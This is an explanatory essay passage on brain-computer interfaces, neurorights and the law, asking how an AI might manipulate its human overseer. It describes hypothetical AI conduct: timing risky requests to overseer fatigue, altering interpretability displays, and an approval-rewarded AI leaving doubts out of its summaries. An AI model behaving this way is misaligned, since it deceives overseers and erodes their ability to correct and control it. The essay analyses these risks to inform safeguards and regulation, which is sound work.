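Phones already keep people in contact with software for much of the day. A BCI that its user never took off would extend that contact and might leave an overseer less time to think a decision over or discuss it with someone else. Repetition matters to some forms of manipulation, such as nagging, which works by wearing people down. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that people whose resistance is worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. But the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues involved single conversations, so they cannot show whether influence grows over a year of contact or whether people learn to ignore it.

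Dependence on the device could add pressure. The patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor gives in partly because the relationship matters. An overseer who speaks or works through a BCI might likewise hesitate to refuse an AI's requests if the same company ran both the AI and the device, even if nobody made a threat. An overseer with an implant could also find it hard to leave the relationship, since Schroder and colleagues note that a disabled BCI may require surgery. A healthy overseer with a headset can take it off if the job allows it.

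Both problems also exist without BCIs. A person can be in constant contact with a chatbot, and an employee can depend on a company's software for a living. Dependence on an implant would be stronger because it would extend to the person's body and, in some cases, their ability to speak.

### Small channels and large promises

Sceptics can reply that today's devices are too limited to give an AI much new ability to manipulate people. In the 2020 survey of eight BCI designs that Schroder and colleagues reproduce, the two designs with the most recording channels, one of them an early Neuralink device, had no stimulation channels. The five designs that could stimulate had between 4 and 32 stimulation channels. Schroder and colleagues also write that nobody currently uses BCIs to augment normal brain function. In 2026, an AI trying to manipulate an overseer would have far more ways to do it through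 an ordinary chat window than through a brain link.

This is a good reply for now, but it gets weaker as the technology improves. People who want BCIs to keep humans in control of AI are counting on devices that can do much more than today's, so they cannot rely on the current limits as a safeguard. According to Afina, the American military research agency DARPA asked as early as 2018 for proposals for interfaces that would need no surgery and would send information in both directions between soldiers and machines.

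Designers could keep the channel narrow. niplav considers a device that could send only a few bits to very specific parts of the brain, but says that this restriction would make it less useful and that its effects might still spread, because the brain does not consist of separate modules. A device that only records brain activity avoids both problems and would still let an overseer send commands. Overseers would have to give up the hope of receiving an AI's knowledge directly, but screens can already deliver information faster than people can think about it.

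Another reply is that text already persuades people so well that a BCI would hardly matter. If so, that is a problem for oversight in general. It also weakens the case for augmentation, because a faster link would not stop AI from persuading people through text. But many participants in the DeepMind experiments did not change their minds, and a method that worked on people who resist argument could be useful to a manipulator. No one has measured whether a brain link would persuade them.

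### Whether an overseer would notice

A BCI could also help overseers resist manipulation, for example by giving them more information. Afina suggests that comprehensive data, delivered through an interface connected to AI, might help users evaluate what they are told, but she adds that researchers would first need to understand these connections much better.

The benefit of a brain link depends on where the information comes from. niplav describes a risk that exists even without a BCI. Researchers use interpretability tools to look inside an AI, and a sufficiently capable AI that understood both the tools and human psychology might change what the tools display to influence the person looking. Sending the same display to the brain more quickly would not make it more trustworthy. An overseer would gain more from a slower source that the AI could not affect, such as a colleague or a separately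 built monitoring system.

Software might instead warn people when an AI is trying to manipulate them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that reveals manipulative tactics during a conversation. Its test is whether the interface reduces the AI's effect on what people believe, which is a better measure than whether people say they feel warned. The DeepMind results suggest that warnings about tactics could miss much of an AI's influence, because an AI that used far fewer manipulative tactics was usually just as effective. For example, an AI can mislead someone with a careful selection of true facts, none of which would need a warning on its own.

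Monitoring the overseer's own state is a further possibility. With the invented figures used above, a system could hold back requests whenever the detector flagged a lapse. Among the remaining moments, fewer than 1 percent would be real lapses, and the overseer would miss

0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 10 percent

of dangerous requests, instead of 12 percent. The improvement is much smaller than the damage the same detector could do in the wrong hands, where it raised the figure to 19 percent. Lapses are rare in this example, so avoiding them changes little, while seeking them out changes a lot. Holding requests back would also interrupt the work almost a fifth of the time. Monitoring would be worth more if the AI were already picking bad moments by other means.

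Detecting manipulation would be harder than detecting tiredness. Bagley and colleagues think future tools might borrow from banks' fraud-detection software, which looks for departures from a customer's usual behaviour. But people also change their minds for good reasons, so a detector trained on an overseer's habits might raise a false alarm when the overseer had learned something important. It might also miss influence that had been gradual enough to become a habit.

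None of the studies described here tested an AI that was trying to manipulate an overseer through a BCI. The persuasion experiments didn't use a BCI, and the stimulation experiments involved neither an AI nor an overseer. Until someone compares the same overseers checking the same AI with and without a BCI, estimates of the added risk will depend on how far one thinks these results apply to AI oversight.

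## Mental privacy, mental integrity and cognitive liberty

Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that protect the brain and mind against misuse of neurotechnology. Mental privacy is the right to keep others from learning one's mental states without consent. An AI that used brain recordings to tell when its overseer was tired would violate this right if the overseer had not consented. Mental integrity is the right not to have one's mental states altered without consent, which an AI could violate by stimulating its overseer's brain. Cognitive liberty is the freedom to control one's own mind, and it protects both people who refuse neurotechnology and people who want to use it.

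### Where neurorights came from

Cognitive liberty is the oldest of these ideas. According to *Minding rights* (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023), Richard Glen Boire coined the term in essays around 2000. He was responding to debates about brain imaging and mind reading. In 2004 Wrye Sententia, who came to the subject through cognitive enhancement, called this liberty "the necessary substrate for just about every other freedom". Marcello Ienca tells this history in *On Neurorights* (2021). From early on, the idea served both people who wanted to alter their own minds and people who wanted others to leave their minds alone.

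Ienca and Andorno (2017) gave the first full list of these rights in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*. They endorsed cognitive liberty as a protection against coercion and proposed new rights to mental privacy and psychological continuity. They also wanted to widen the existing European right to mental integrity, which they thought lawyers understood too narrowly as a right to mental health.

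The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues published a separate set of proposals in the same year. Yuste told Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, that his concern grew out of work in his laboratory, where his team had learned to decode activity in the visual cortex of mice and manipulate it with lasers. The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded, now promotes five neurorights: mental privacy, identity, agency, fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias. Identity and agency largely overlap with mental integrity and cognitive liberty, and the last two of the five concern fairness.

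### Which right manipulation offends

The right to mental privacy that Ienca and Andorno propose covers any information a device records from a person's brain, including signals the person cannot control or does not know about. People normally keep a secret by deciding not to tell it, but a brain recording can reveal it anyway.

Their test for mental integrity is stricter. An act threatens it only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, lacks the person's informed consent, and causes them physical or psychological harm. Psychological continuity protects a person's identity, habits of thought and preferences from changes that others make without consent, even if those changes cause no harm. An attacker who hijacked a brain stimulator would violate mental privacy by stealing its data and mental integrity by damaging brain tissue. Changing the user's emotions might violate only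 psychological continuity.

The legal scholar Nita Farahany defines cognitive liberty more broadly, as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. Ienca and Andorno think a right against coercion is not enough by itself, because someone can intrude on a person's mind without the person noticing.

An AI that uses a headset to find out when its overseer is tired violates mental privacy, unless the overseer agreed to that use. If it then submits a risky request while the overseer is tired, it has not altered the overseer's neural signals, so it does not violate mental integrity as Ienca and Andorno define it. It would still violate cognitive liberty in Farahany's sense, because it exploits the overseer's weakened judgement to get a decision.

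Stimulation that made an overseer less cautious would meet the first two conditions for a threat to mental integrity but perhaps not the third, because the overseer might feel well while approving a plan that harmed other people. Psychological continuity fits this case better. Ienca and Andorno illustrate it with a 2016 experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, who used magnetic stimulation to temporarily suppress part of the frontal cortex. Participants then reacted more positively to criticism of their country. This effect is closer to a changed judgement than a slower fear response to a picture is, but it is still far from making someone trust an AI.

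### An advertisement that changes a mood

An advertisement that makes an overseer anxious just before a shift alters their mental state without consent, but hardly anyone would call this a violation of rights. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues, 2023) gives a harsher example, in which someone's loved one sincerely calls them a disappointment. The remark could be devastating, but a right to be free of all such harm would require people to live in isolation.

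Ienca and Andorno avoid this problem by requiring direct access to neural signals, since an advertisement reaches the brain through the eyes and ears. Zohny and colleagues consider directness a poor test. They describe an experiment in which two people helped a third play a game like Tetris by sending signals to the third person's brain. Magnetic stimulation made the receiver see a flash of light, which meant a block should rotate. The signal bypassed the eyes, but the receiver could still doubt it and had reason to, because the senders sometimes sent false signals.

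Zohny and colleagues judge an influence by whether it bypasses a person's reasoning. As a hypothetical illustration of the boundary, someone who hears an argument that the Earth is flat can reject it, even if the words arrive through stimulation of the auditory cortex, but someone whose brain a device has altered so that they simply believe it had no chance to reject it. On this view, the anxious overseer has no complaint about mental integrity, because viewers can usually notice an advertisement's effect and discount it. Subliminal advertising is harder to excuse, since people cannot assess what they do not perceive. Ienca and Andorno treat it as a threat to psychological continuity.

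Zohny and colleagues add that a threat to mental integrity must also tend to leave people feeling alienated from their own mental states. Otherwise, they argue, mental integrity would just be another name for autonomy. This condition makes the concept more precise but less useful for protecting overseers. If an AI's idea felt like the overseer's own, the overseer would not feel alienated, so the most successful manipulation would not count as a threat to mental integrity. It would still undermine the overseer's autonomy, so a rule meant to protect oversight would have to cover that harm as well.

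### Consent before and after an implant

Ienca and Andorno cite a study of deep brain stimulation in which more than half of the patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. One said, "I feel like a robot". These patients had agreed to the treatment, so by Ienca and Andorno's definition nobody threatened their mental integrity. Zohny and colleagues reply that treatment can diminish mental integrity even when the patient consents, and may still be worthwhile because it lets the patient do things that matter more.

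*Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) examines whether consent given before an implant covers what happens afterwards. People who join trials may agree in writing to have the device removed when the study ends, but by then some depend on it and experience it as part of themselves. A woman known as Patient R, whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures, described losing "a part of me" when she had to give it up against her wishes.

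Zhao and Lin argue that the original consent to the surgery and the research can be valid without settling the question of removal, because nobody can know beforehand what living with the device will be like. One objection is that people can bind their future selves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Zhao and Lin answer that doctors generally do not hold competent patients to an advance directive once those patients have changed their minds. They propose that researchers ask for consent again at intervals, and that participants be able to leave a study without giving up the implant. Their evidence consists of individual cases and small interview studies, so it does not show how common the problem is.

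An overseer who lets an employer record their alertness has not agreed to everything a later decoder might extract from the recordings. Harper and Istace (2024), in *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*, warn that the gap between what people think they have agreed to and what their data reveal may grow over time. They suggest a right to withdraw consent when analysts become able to learn more from the data. Similarly, consent to stimulation for one purpose should not cover a software update that changes the stimulation's effect.

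Asking an overseer for consent again is a weaker safeguard if the device can influence the answer. Zhao and Lin give weight to the later decision because experience has informed it, but stimulation that makes an overseer more agreeable may also make them more willing to accept further stimulation. If pausing the stimulation is medically safe, someone could ask the overseer again after a period without it. Whoever asks should be independent of both the employer and the manufacturer.

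A dependent user could also have a claim to the device itself. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* starts from the philosophical thesis that objects outside the brain can be part of the mind. If that is true, a permanent implant is a strong candidate, and the right to mental integrity might protect it. If an organisation disabled an overseer's hacked implant, it might protect the public but intrude on the overseer's mind. The overseer could agree in advance to an emergency shutdown, but Zhao and Lin's doubts about advance consent would apply there too.

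### A device as a condition of the job

A company might require everyone who supervises its AI to wear a headset that measures alertness, so that an employee could refuse only by giving up the job. Harper and Istace think people may come to see such monitoring of air traffic controllers and truck drivers as necessary for public safety. They doubt that consent means much when one side has so much more power, and they warn that an employer could collect data for safety and later use it to punish or profile staff. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology also warns against workplace profiling, according to *Closed-loop cognitive state control*.

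Whether safety can justify the requirement depends on which right it affects. Human rights law treats freedom of thought inside the mind as absolute, so no public benefit can justify violating it. Privacy is a relative right, which governments may limit for a legitimate purpose if the limit is necessary and proportionate. Ienca and Andorno think mental privacy should be relative too. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe wants it to be absolute, and would not allow compulsory mind reading even for national security.

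If mental privacy is relative, the employer still has to show that the headset is necessary. That would be difficult today because software detected sleep loss poorly in Lin's tests. Shorter shifts and reaction-time checks would intrude less. A much better detector would strengthen the employer's case.

Monitoring could also change the behaviour it measures. *Promises but Also Perils* discusses José Muñoz's call for research into whether regular users learn to regulate their thoughts because a device might reveal them. Nobody knows yet, but if they do, an overseer who feared that the company would read hesitation as poor performance might learn to suppress doubts, which are part of what the company needs from an overseer.

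Requiring employees to accept stimulation is more serious. Harper and Istace say employers might want to enhance workers such as pilots, armed police and surgeons. They conclude that forced or nearly forced enhancement would violate workers' privacy and integrity, and recommend that legislation uphold a right not to enhance at work. They rate a formal job requirement to enhance as a grave but unlikely risk. They consider softer pressure, in which devices become so common that they are hard to refuse, less grave but more likely.

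Cognitive liberty gives a clear answer to a formal requirement to enhance but not to informal pressure, because one overseer's free choice to enhance can make it harder for a colleague to refuse. *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace* raises the question of whether employees need protection from themselves as well as from their employers. A rule meant to defend cognitive liberty by protecting employees from their own choices would also limit that liberty.

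### The dispute over new rights

Ligthart and colleagues, who include both supporters and critics of neurorights, describe three positions. Some scholars want new rights, others want courts and treaty bodies to reinterpret existing ones, and a few think existing rights are adequate as they stand.

Advocates of new rights argue that the existing ones leave gaps. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann, in *It's Time for Neuro – Rights*, argue that the drafters of today's treaties did not foresee technology that reads or alters the brain directly. They point out that the official commentary on the main treaty right to privacy does not discuss the privacy of thoughts. Courts could extend existing rights case by case, but supporters of new ones think this would take too long.

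The right to bodily integrity may not provide the missing protection. Ligthart and colleagues observe that stimulation through the scalp can seriously interfere with the mind while doing little or nothing to the body. Ienca argues that freedom of thought was mainly meant to protect conscience and religion, and it is unclear whether it covers states such as tiredness or a shift in mood.

Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, gives the most thorough reply. Lawmakers write human rights in general terms to cover cases nobody foresaw, so an old treaty does not necessarily have a gap. The right to privacy already covers the bedroom without a separate right to bedroom privacy, and Bublitz asks why the mind should be different. He also finds the proposals too vague for a court to apply. Under an earlier version of the Foundation's list, people would have "ultimate control over their own decision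 making", which some philosophers think nobody has.

Bublitz also worries that adding five human rights at once could make all human rights easier to ignore, because they have force partly because there are few of them. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre told Spichak that calling for new rights could do more immediate damage, because it implies that existing rights do not cover the problem, which gives companies "a free pass". She would rather test the existing rights in court first.

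The two sides have moved closer together. In their article, Yuste and colleagues wrote that new human rights were needed. The Neurorights Foundation's mission page now describes neurorights as "not new human rights" but as protections grounded in existing treaties or developed by interpreting them, though its homepage still calls for a "novel protection framework". Bublitz accepts that the law on manipulation may have loopholes. He thinks lawyers need a theory of which influences are impermissible more than another declaration that manipulation is wrong.

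When applied to overseers, the critics' arguments are most convincing on monitoring. Bublitz doubts that neural data differ much from search histories or phone location records. A right limited to neural data would leave an AI free to infer tiredness from slow replies. Farahany's version of cognitive liberty would restrict such inferences, because she wants stronger protection for any biometric data used to infer a mental state. The advocates have a better case on stimulation, which has no close everyday equivalent and can affect the mind without injuring the body.

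### The freedom to link and the public's interest

Cognitive liberty gives a healthy person a strong claim to use a BCI, and the Foundation's principle of fair access to augmentation would strengthen it. But an overseer makes decisions on behalf of other people, who have not agreed to the risk that someone might tamper with the BCI. Farahany accepts that cognitive liberty as a whole must be balanced against its harms to society, though she treats the freedom of thought within it as absolute. Bublitz notes that all human rights limit what a democratic majority can decide. A very strong right to augment oneself could therefore prevent a legislature from setting security rules for the people who supervise powerful AI.

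The conflict is smaller if the law lets people link their minds to machines without entitling them to approve an AI's actions through that link. Harper and Istace list discrimination against augmented people as a risk, although they note that human rights law does not currently protect people on this ground. Asking a healthy overseer to take off a headset at work would be a minor restriction, but excluding someone with paralysis who speaks through an implant would be much harder to justify. A second overseer who did not use a BCI could provide a check without excluding anyone.

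Mental privacy also conflicts with security here. Engineers may need to examine neural recordings to find out whether someone has forged an overseer's signals or planted a backdoor in the decoder, and recordings from an implant can contain inner speech. An organisation could reasonably require such inspections of anyone who approves an AI's actions through a BCI, provided that the inspectors looked only for tampering and did not pass the recordings to the employer or the supervised AI.

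## How laws on neurotechnology and AI treat manipulation

Lawmakers have turned some of these rights into rules that companies must obey, but few of the rules deal with manipulation. American states mostly regulate what companies do with brain recordings. Chile's constitution protects mental integrity in general terms. The European Union's AI Act directly bans some manipulation, whether or not it involves a BCI, but only where significant harm is likely.

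### Brain recordings in American state law

Colorado passed the first American law on neural data in April 2024, and California, Montana and Connecticut had followed by the middle of 2025. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) sets out their definitions, which differ in ways that matter:

| State | In force since | What counts as neural data | Main protection |
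|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process | Stricter rules for sensitive data, if the data serve to identify people |
| California | January 2025 | Measurements of either system, but nothing inferred from non-neural information | Rights to see, correct, delete and limit the data, and to opt out of their sale |
| Montana | October 2025 | Data from neurotechnology, but not physical effects such as pupil size or breathing rate | The state's protections for genetic data, including consent and deletion |
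| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Consent before a company processes the data |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. Connecticut's law therefore covers a headset that records from the scalp, but probably not a wristband that picks up signals in the arm.

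Colorado law gives neural data extra protection as a kind of "biological data", which it defines as data that someone uses, or intends to use, to identify people. A company that studied its customers' moods without trying to identify anyone could argue that the stricter rules do not apply. By contrast, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, California's stricter rules apply only when a company uses the data to infer a person's characteristics. A company that used a headset to work out whether the wearer was tired would probably meet California's condition but might not meet Colorado's.

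Montana's law comes closest to mentioning manipulation. Its definition of neurotechnology includes devices that alter the nervous system's responses, and it covers "mental augmentation", defined as improving cognition and behaviour by recording or manipulating neural activity. But the duties it imposes concern data. The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, stressed consent and the right to delete when he described it in Privacy Daily's *Montana Could Soon Be 3rd State with Neural Data Privacy Law* (2025). Sean Pauzauskie, the Neurorights Foundation's medical director, says in Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices* that the Colorado, California and Montana laws are meant to protect the data, not to regulate any AI that might use them.

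Delaware's governor signed a stricter data law on September 2, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, a company may not sell neural data unless the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer asked for. The company must also give clear notice, obtain consent and keep a record of that consent for five years. The law also covers inferences from other data when a company uses them to reveal something sensitive, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026).

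The Delaware law generally applies to companies that handle the personal data of at least 10,000 consumers in the state, or 5,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling such data. The governor's office calls this the lowest threshold in the country. A company that served only a few hundred implant users would still be exempt.

### What Vermont left out

Vermont nearly passed a law that directly addressed manipulation. Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), as first drafted, defined "consciousness bypass" as using electrical or optical stimuli to manipulate someone's brain activity without their conscious awareness. The draft would have barred manufacturers from letting a BCI bypass a user's conscious decisions unless the user had consented in writing to each category of action the device performed, and the user could have withdrawn that consent at any time.

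The draft also stated that consent obtained through a consciousness bypass was not informed consent. This would have addressed stimulation that makes people more willing to accept further stimulation. Each violation could have cost up to $10,000. The law firm Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) listed the bill among the few that would have let individuals sue.

The draft mentioned electrical and optical stimuli, so it would not have covered the ultrasound that slowed volunteers' fear learning in the experiment by Meijer and colleagues. It also defined a BCI as a device that lets its user interact with a computer by brain activity alone, which seems to exclude devices that only stimulate the brain.

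Legislators removed nearly all of this before the governor signed the bill on May 18, 2026. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity, but it defines no terms, places no duty on companies and sets no penalty. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* still counts it among five state laws on neural data. The act leaves an advisory council to propose definitions and further protections by January 15, 2027.

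### California's limit on employers

The law most likely to affect an overseer is a California employment law, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. Most laws signed that year take effect the following January. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to collect neural data, or to recognise or predict anyone's emotional state. It makes no exception for employees who agree. An AI company in California that required its overseers to wear alertness headsets would have a serious legal problem.

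The law may even prevent employers from giving overseers BCIs for sending commands. It defines a surveillance tool as almost any device that collects data on employees' actions or communications without a person watching directly. A BCI has to collect neural data to work, and its decoder is usually an AI model. The law's wording seems to cover this case, though legislators probably did not have it in mind.

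An employer could cite a clause stating that the section does not prohibit tools used "to ensure safety", since supervising a dangerous AI is arguably a safety purpose. But the same sentence continues with "or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban, so a court might conclude that safety never excuses collecting neural data. The law also exempts some defence, space and aircraft work where a federal rule or contract makes the monitoring reasonably necessary.

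The penalty is up to 500 dollars for each violation, and the law does not say how to count violations. For a company that monitored 20 overseers over 250 working days, the maximum could be

20 × $500 = $10,000

if each person counted once, or

20 × 250 × $500 = $2,500,000

if each day counted separately. The first sum would not deter a large AI company. A court order to stop the monitoring might.

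### Chile and the Emotiv headset

In 2021, Chile instead amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires legislators to regulate the use of technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. It does not define manipulation or set penalties.

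Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator, soon brought a test case. He had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and chosen its free licence. According to José Muñoz's essay *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), Girardi could not access his own recordings without paying for a "Pro" licence. Emotiv kept recordings in its cloud even if users deleted their accounts, and its privacy policy allowed it to share them for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved. Muñoz contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, so he is not a neutral source.

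In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi and, as Spichak reports, ordered Emotiv to erase his data. Muñoz writes that this was the first time a court had held that a consumer neurotechnology company violated someone's constitutional rights by failing to protect their brain data.

The Chilean law professors Danielle Zaror Miralles and Pablo Contreras argue that the new amendment was irrelevant to the outcome, because Emotiv deleted the recordings in line with existing data protection law. The ruling also gives little guidance on manipulation. Emotiv's headset recorded Girardi's brain activity but did not stimulate his brain, so the judges had no reason to decide when influencing a brain violates mental integrity.

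### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Of the binding laws described here, only the AI Act has a detailed prohibition of manipulation. Article 5 has applied since February 2, 2025, as Chaudhuri notes in *Playing with the Brain* (2025). The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* contains four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
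2. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The techniques aim to distort the person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision, and the person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

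The European Commission's guidelines add a fifth condition, which is a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* examines each condition and concludes that the threshold is high. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators weigh how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the affected people are.

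BCIs appear in a recital, one of the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals do not create duties. The European Commission's *Recital 29* states that "machine-brain interfaces" could make manipulation easier because they allow more control over the stimuli a person receives. It adds that a technique can count as manipulation even if the person is aware of it, as long as they cannot resist it. That would cover an overseer who knew that a device was making them calmer but could not resist the effect.

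The recital exempts lawful medical treatment, so a doctor who stimulates a patient's brain with consent does not break the rule. It also exempts common advertising practices that comply with other laws.

IAPP's *Neurotechnologies under the EU AI Act* lists exceptions to the Act for personal use and for systems that exist only for scientific research or for military and national security purposes. A company testing an unreleased model on its own staff might claim the research exception, even though the people overseeing that model could be the ones who most need protection.

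Article 5 also doesn't cover manipulation without AI. *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, from Bocconi's Institute for European Policymaking, gives the example of an endlessly scrolling feed that a company has tuned by ordinary testing. Users might find it as hard to resist as a feed tuned by machine learning.

### Recommendations without legal force

International bodies have gone further than most legislatures, but states can ignore their recommendations. In its 2025 Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, UNESCO asks states to prevent uses that enable manipulation, coercive control or unlawful surveillance. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) notes that the Recommendation imposes no enforceable prohibitions and is mainly useful as a common standard for national reforms.

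The UN Secretary-General's report A/81/351, dated August 27, 2026, is firmer but narrower, covering police, courts and prisons. According to Inside BCI (2026), António Guterres recommends that states prohibit the compulsory use of neurotechnology in justice systems. This would cover devices that claim to detect lies or read intentions, as well as neuromodulation, which changes the activity of the nervous system. He also recommends prohibiting the use of neurotechnology for social control or to force people to conform.

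Police in India have tested suspects since the 2000s with a headset and software that looks for signs that they experienced a crime. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing a person to take a related brain-wave test violated the protection against self-incrimination. The judges relied on an existing right, which supports critics who think courts can often manage without new ones.

The report also matters to people who have never been arrested. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), it warns that governments could obtain recordings from gaming or wellness headsets, or use them as evidence in court. After an accident, investigators might similarly ask for an overseer's recordings to find out whether the overseer was paying attention.

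The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, comes closest to addressing the problem of an AI influencing its overseer. Its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, concerns systems that infer a person's mental state, adapt their influence to it and then observe the result, which can improve the next attempt. A regulator who inspected each recording separately might find that the company had stored them all properly but miss how the system was steering the person.

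ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the group's proposal as a shift from individual devices and data privacy to a systemic approach. This would mean also examining the cloud services, models and business practices behind a device. The group acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and wants rules proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities.

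### A company sells brain recordings

Existing laws work best on a simple case, such as a headset company selling its customers' recordings to an advertiser without asking them. In Connecticut, the company would be liable if the state showed that the recordings measured central nervous system activity and that the company had processed them without consent. The state would not need to prove that anyone was harmed or that the advertiser had influenced a purchase.

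From January, Delaware's law will be stricter still. Besides getting the customer's consent, the company will have to show that the sale was strictly necessary for a service the customer requested, which is hard to imagine for a sale to an advertiser.

The same sale could be legal in California, where a company that gives proper notice can generally sell an adult customer's data until the customer opts out. In Colorado, the company could argue that it was not using the recordings to identify anyone.

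Even where the law requires consent, that consent may mean little. The Neurorights Foundation examined 30 user agreements for consumer neurotechnology, and Spichak reports that 29 would give the company enough rights over users' data to sell it. A regulator would then have to argue about whether clicking "I agree" was valid consent, which is harder than showing that the company never asked.

An overseer who wore the headset for work might have no claim under a consumer law. Delaware's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context, although some of the state's new profiling rules cover employees. California's employment law would help more because it forbids the employer from collecting the recordings.

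Most countries outside the United States have general data protection laws. According to Tech Policy Press' *Neurodata*, many of these laws' requirements are likely to cover personal data from consumer neurotechnology, even where the law doesn't mention the brain.

### Stimulation that raises spending

In the second case, an implant stimulates the brain to treat low mood, and its maker quietly adjusts the stimulation so that users buy more from the company's online shop. No existing device is known to do this, but Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) warns that companies selling implants could use stimulation to manipulate people's decisions.

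American data laws would cover only part of the scheme. The company might have broken rules on consent or the use of sensitive data if it used brain recordings to choose when to stimulate people. But those rules wouldn't cover stimulating everyone at seven in the evening, which requires no neural data. Vermont's abandoned draft would have applied directly if the pulses were electrical and the implant also let its user control a computer.

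The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Secretly changing a medical treatment to increase sales seems to be both. But Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC has to apply these tests case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices, which is the FDA's job.

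In the EU, Article 5 would apply only if an AI system was involved, and a program that followed a fixed timetable might not qualify as one. A defendant could also argue that an electrical pulse is not a subliminal technique, since the recital's examples are sounds and images that people cannot perceive. That defence is fairly weak, because the recital also mentions machine-brain interfaces and has broader wording about people who cannot resist a technique.

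The harder thing to prove is harm. Suppose the stimulation made a million users each spend an extra 5 euros a month. The company would gain

1,000,000 × 5 × 12 = 60 million euros a year

but each user would lose only 60. The guidelines count scale among the factors, yet, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, they also expect the effect on each individual to be material and significant. A user who lost their savings would have a much stronger case than a million users who each bought a few things they did not need.

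European consumer law fits this case better because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies with or without AI and requires no significant harm. A regulator has to show only that the practice was likely to influence an average consumer's decision to buy, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. The company's comparison of sales with and without the adjustment would be strong evidence if investigators could obtain it.

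### An AI that shades its reports

The third case matters most for human control. A company rewards an AI for getting its plans approved. The AI learns to leave doubts out of the summaries it sends to its overseer, who reads them through a BCI or on an ordinary screen. Nobody at the company intended this or has noticed it.

Data laws do not help here, because nobody has sold or misused a recording. An AI cannot be liable, so Article 5 of the EU AI Act places its duties on the provider, which develops and supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that supervises its own AI could be both provider and deployer.

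The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation may still apply when no human intended the manipulation. The Commission's first proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and the final text added systems that have that effect. The word "purposefully" still appears before "manipulative", so it is open to argument whose purpose counts. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply even if neither the provider nor the deployer intended harm, unless the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it.

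The recital adds that it may not be possible to presume an intention to distort behaviour when the cause lies outside the system and nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. That would be a poor defence here, because the company chose to reward approvals and researchers have published warnings that such rewards can give an AI an incentive to change its overseer's beliefs.

A more promising defence would be that the summaries were honest mistakes. According to the guidelines, a system that gives misleading information because it hallucinates does not break the rule if the provider has warned users that this can happen. Investigators would need a way to tell random errors from slanted ones. They could check which way the errors lean. Suppose they found 20 serious errors in the summaries, and 18 of them made approval more likely. If each error were equally likely to lean either way, the chance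 of at least 18 leaning towards approval would be

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 1 in 5,000

where 190, 20 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 18, 19 and 20 such errors. This would be strong evidence of a slant, though not of its cause. An AI might be too optimistic for some innocent reason, such as training data in which most plans succeeded. Investigators would learn more by retraining the AI without the reward and seeing whether the slant disappeared, but only the company could easily do that.

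They would also have to show that the overseer would otherwise have refused, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. The likelihood of harm is easy to show if the overseer approved a plan that could injure people, but much harder if the overseer let the AI edit its own activity logs. That decision might injure nobody for years, and a loss of oversight is not in itself physical, psychological or financial harm. However, Recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate over time, which a regulator could use to argue for stepping in early.

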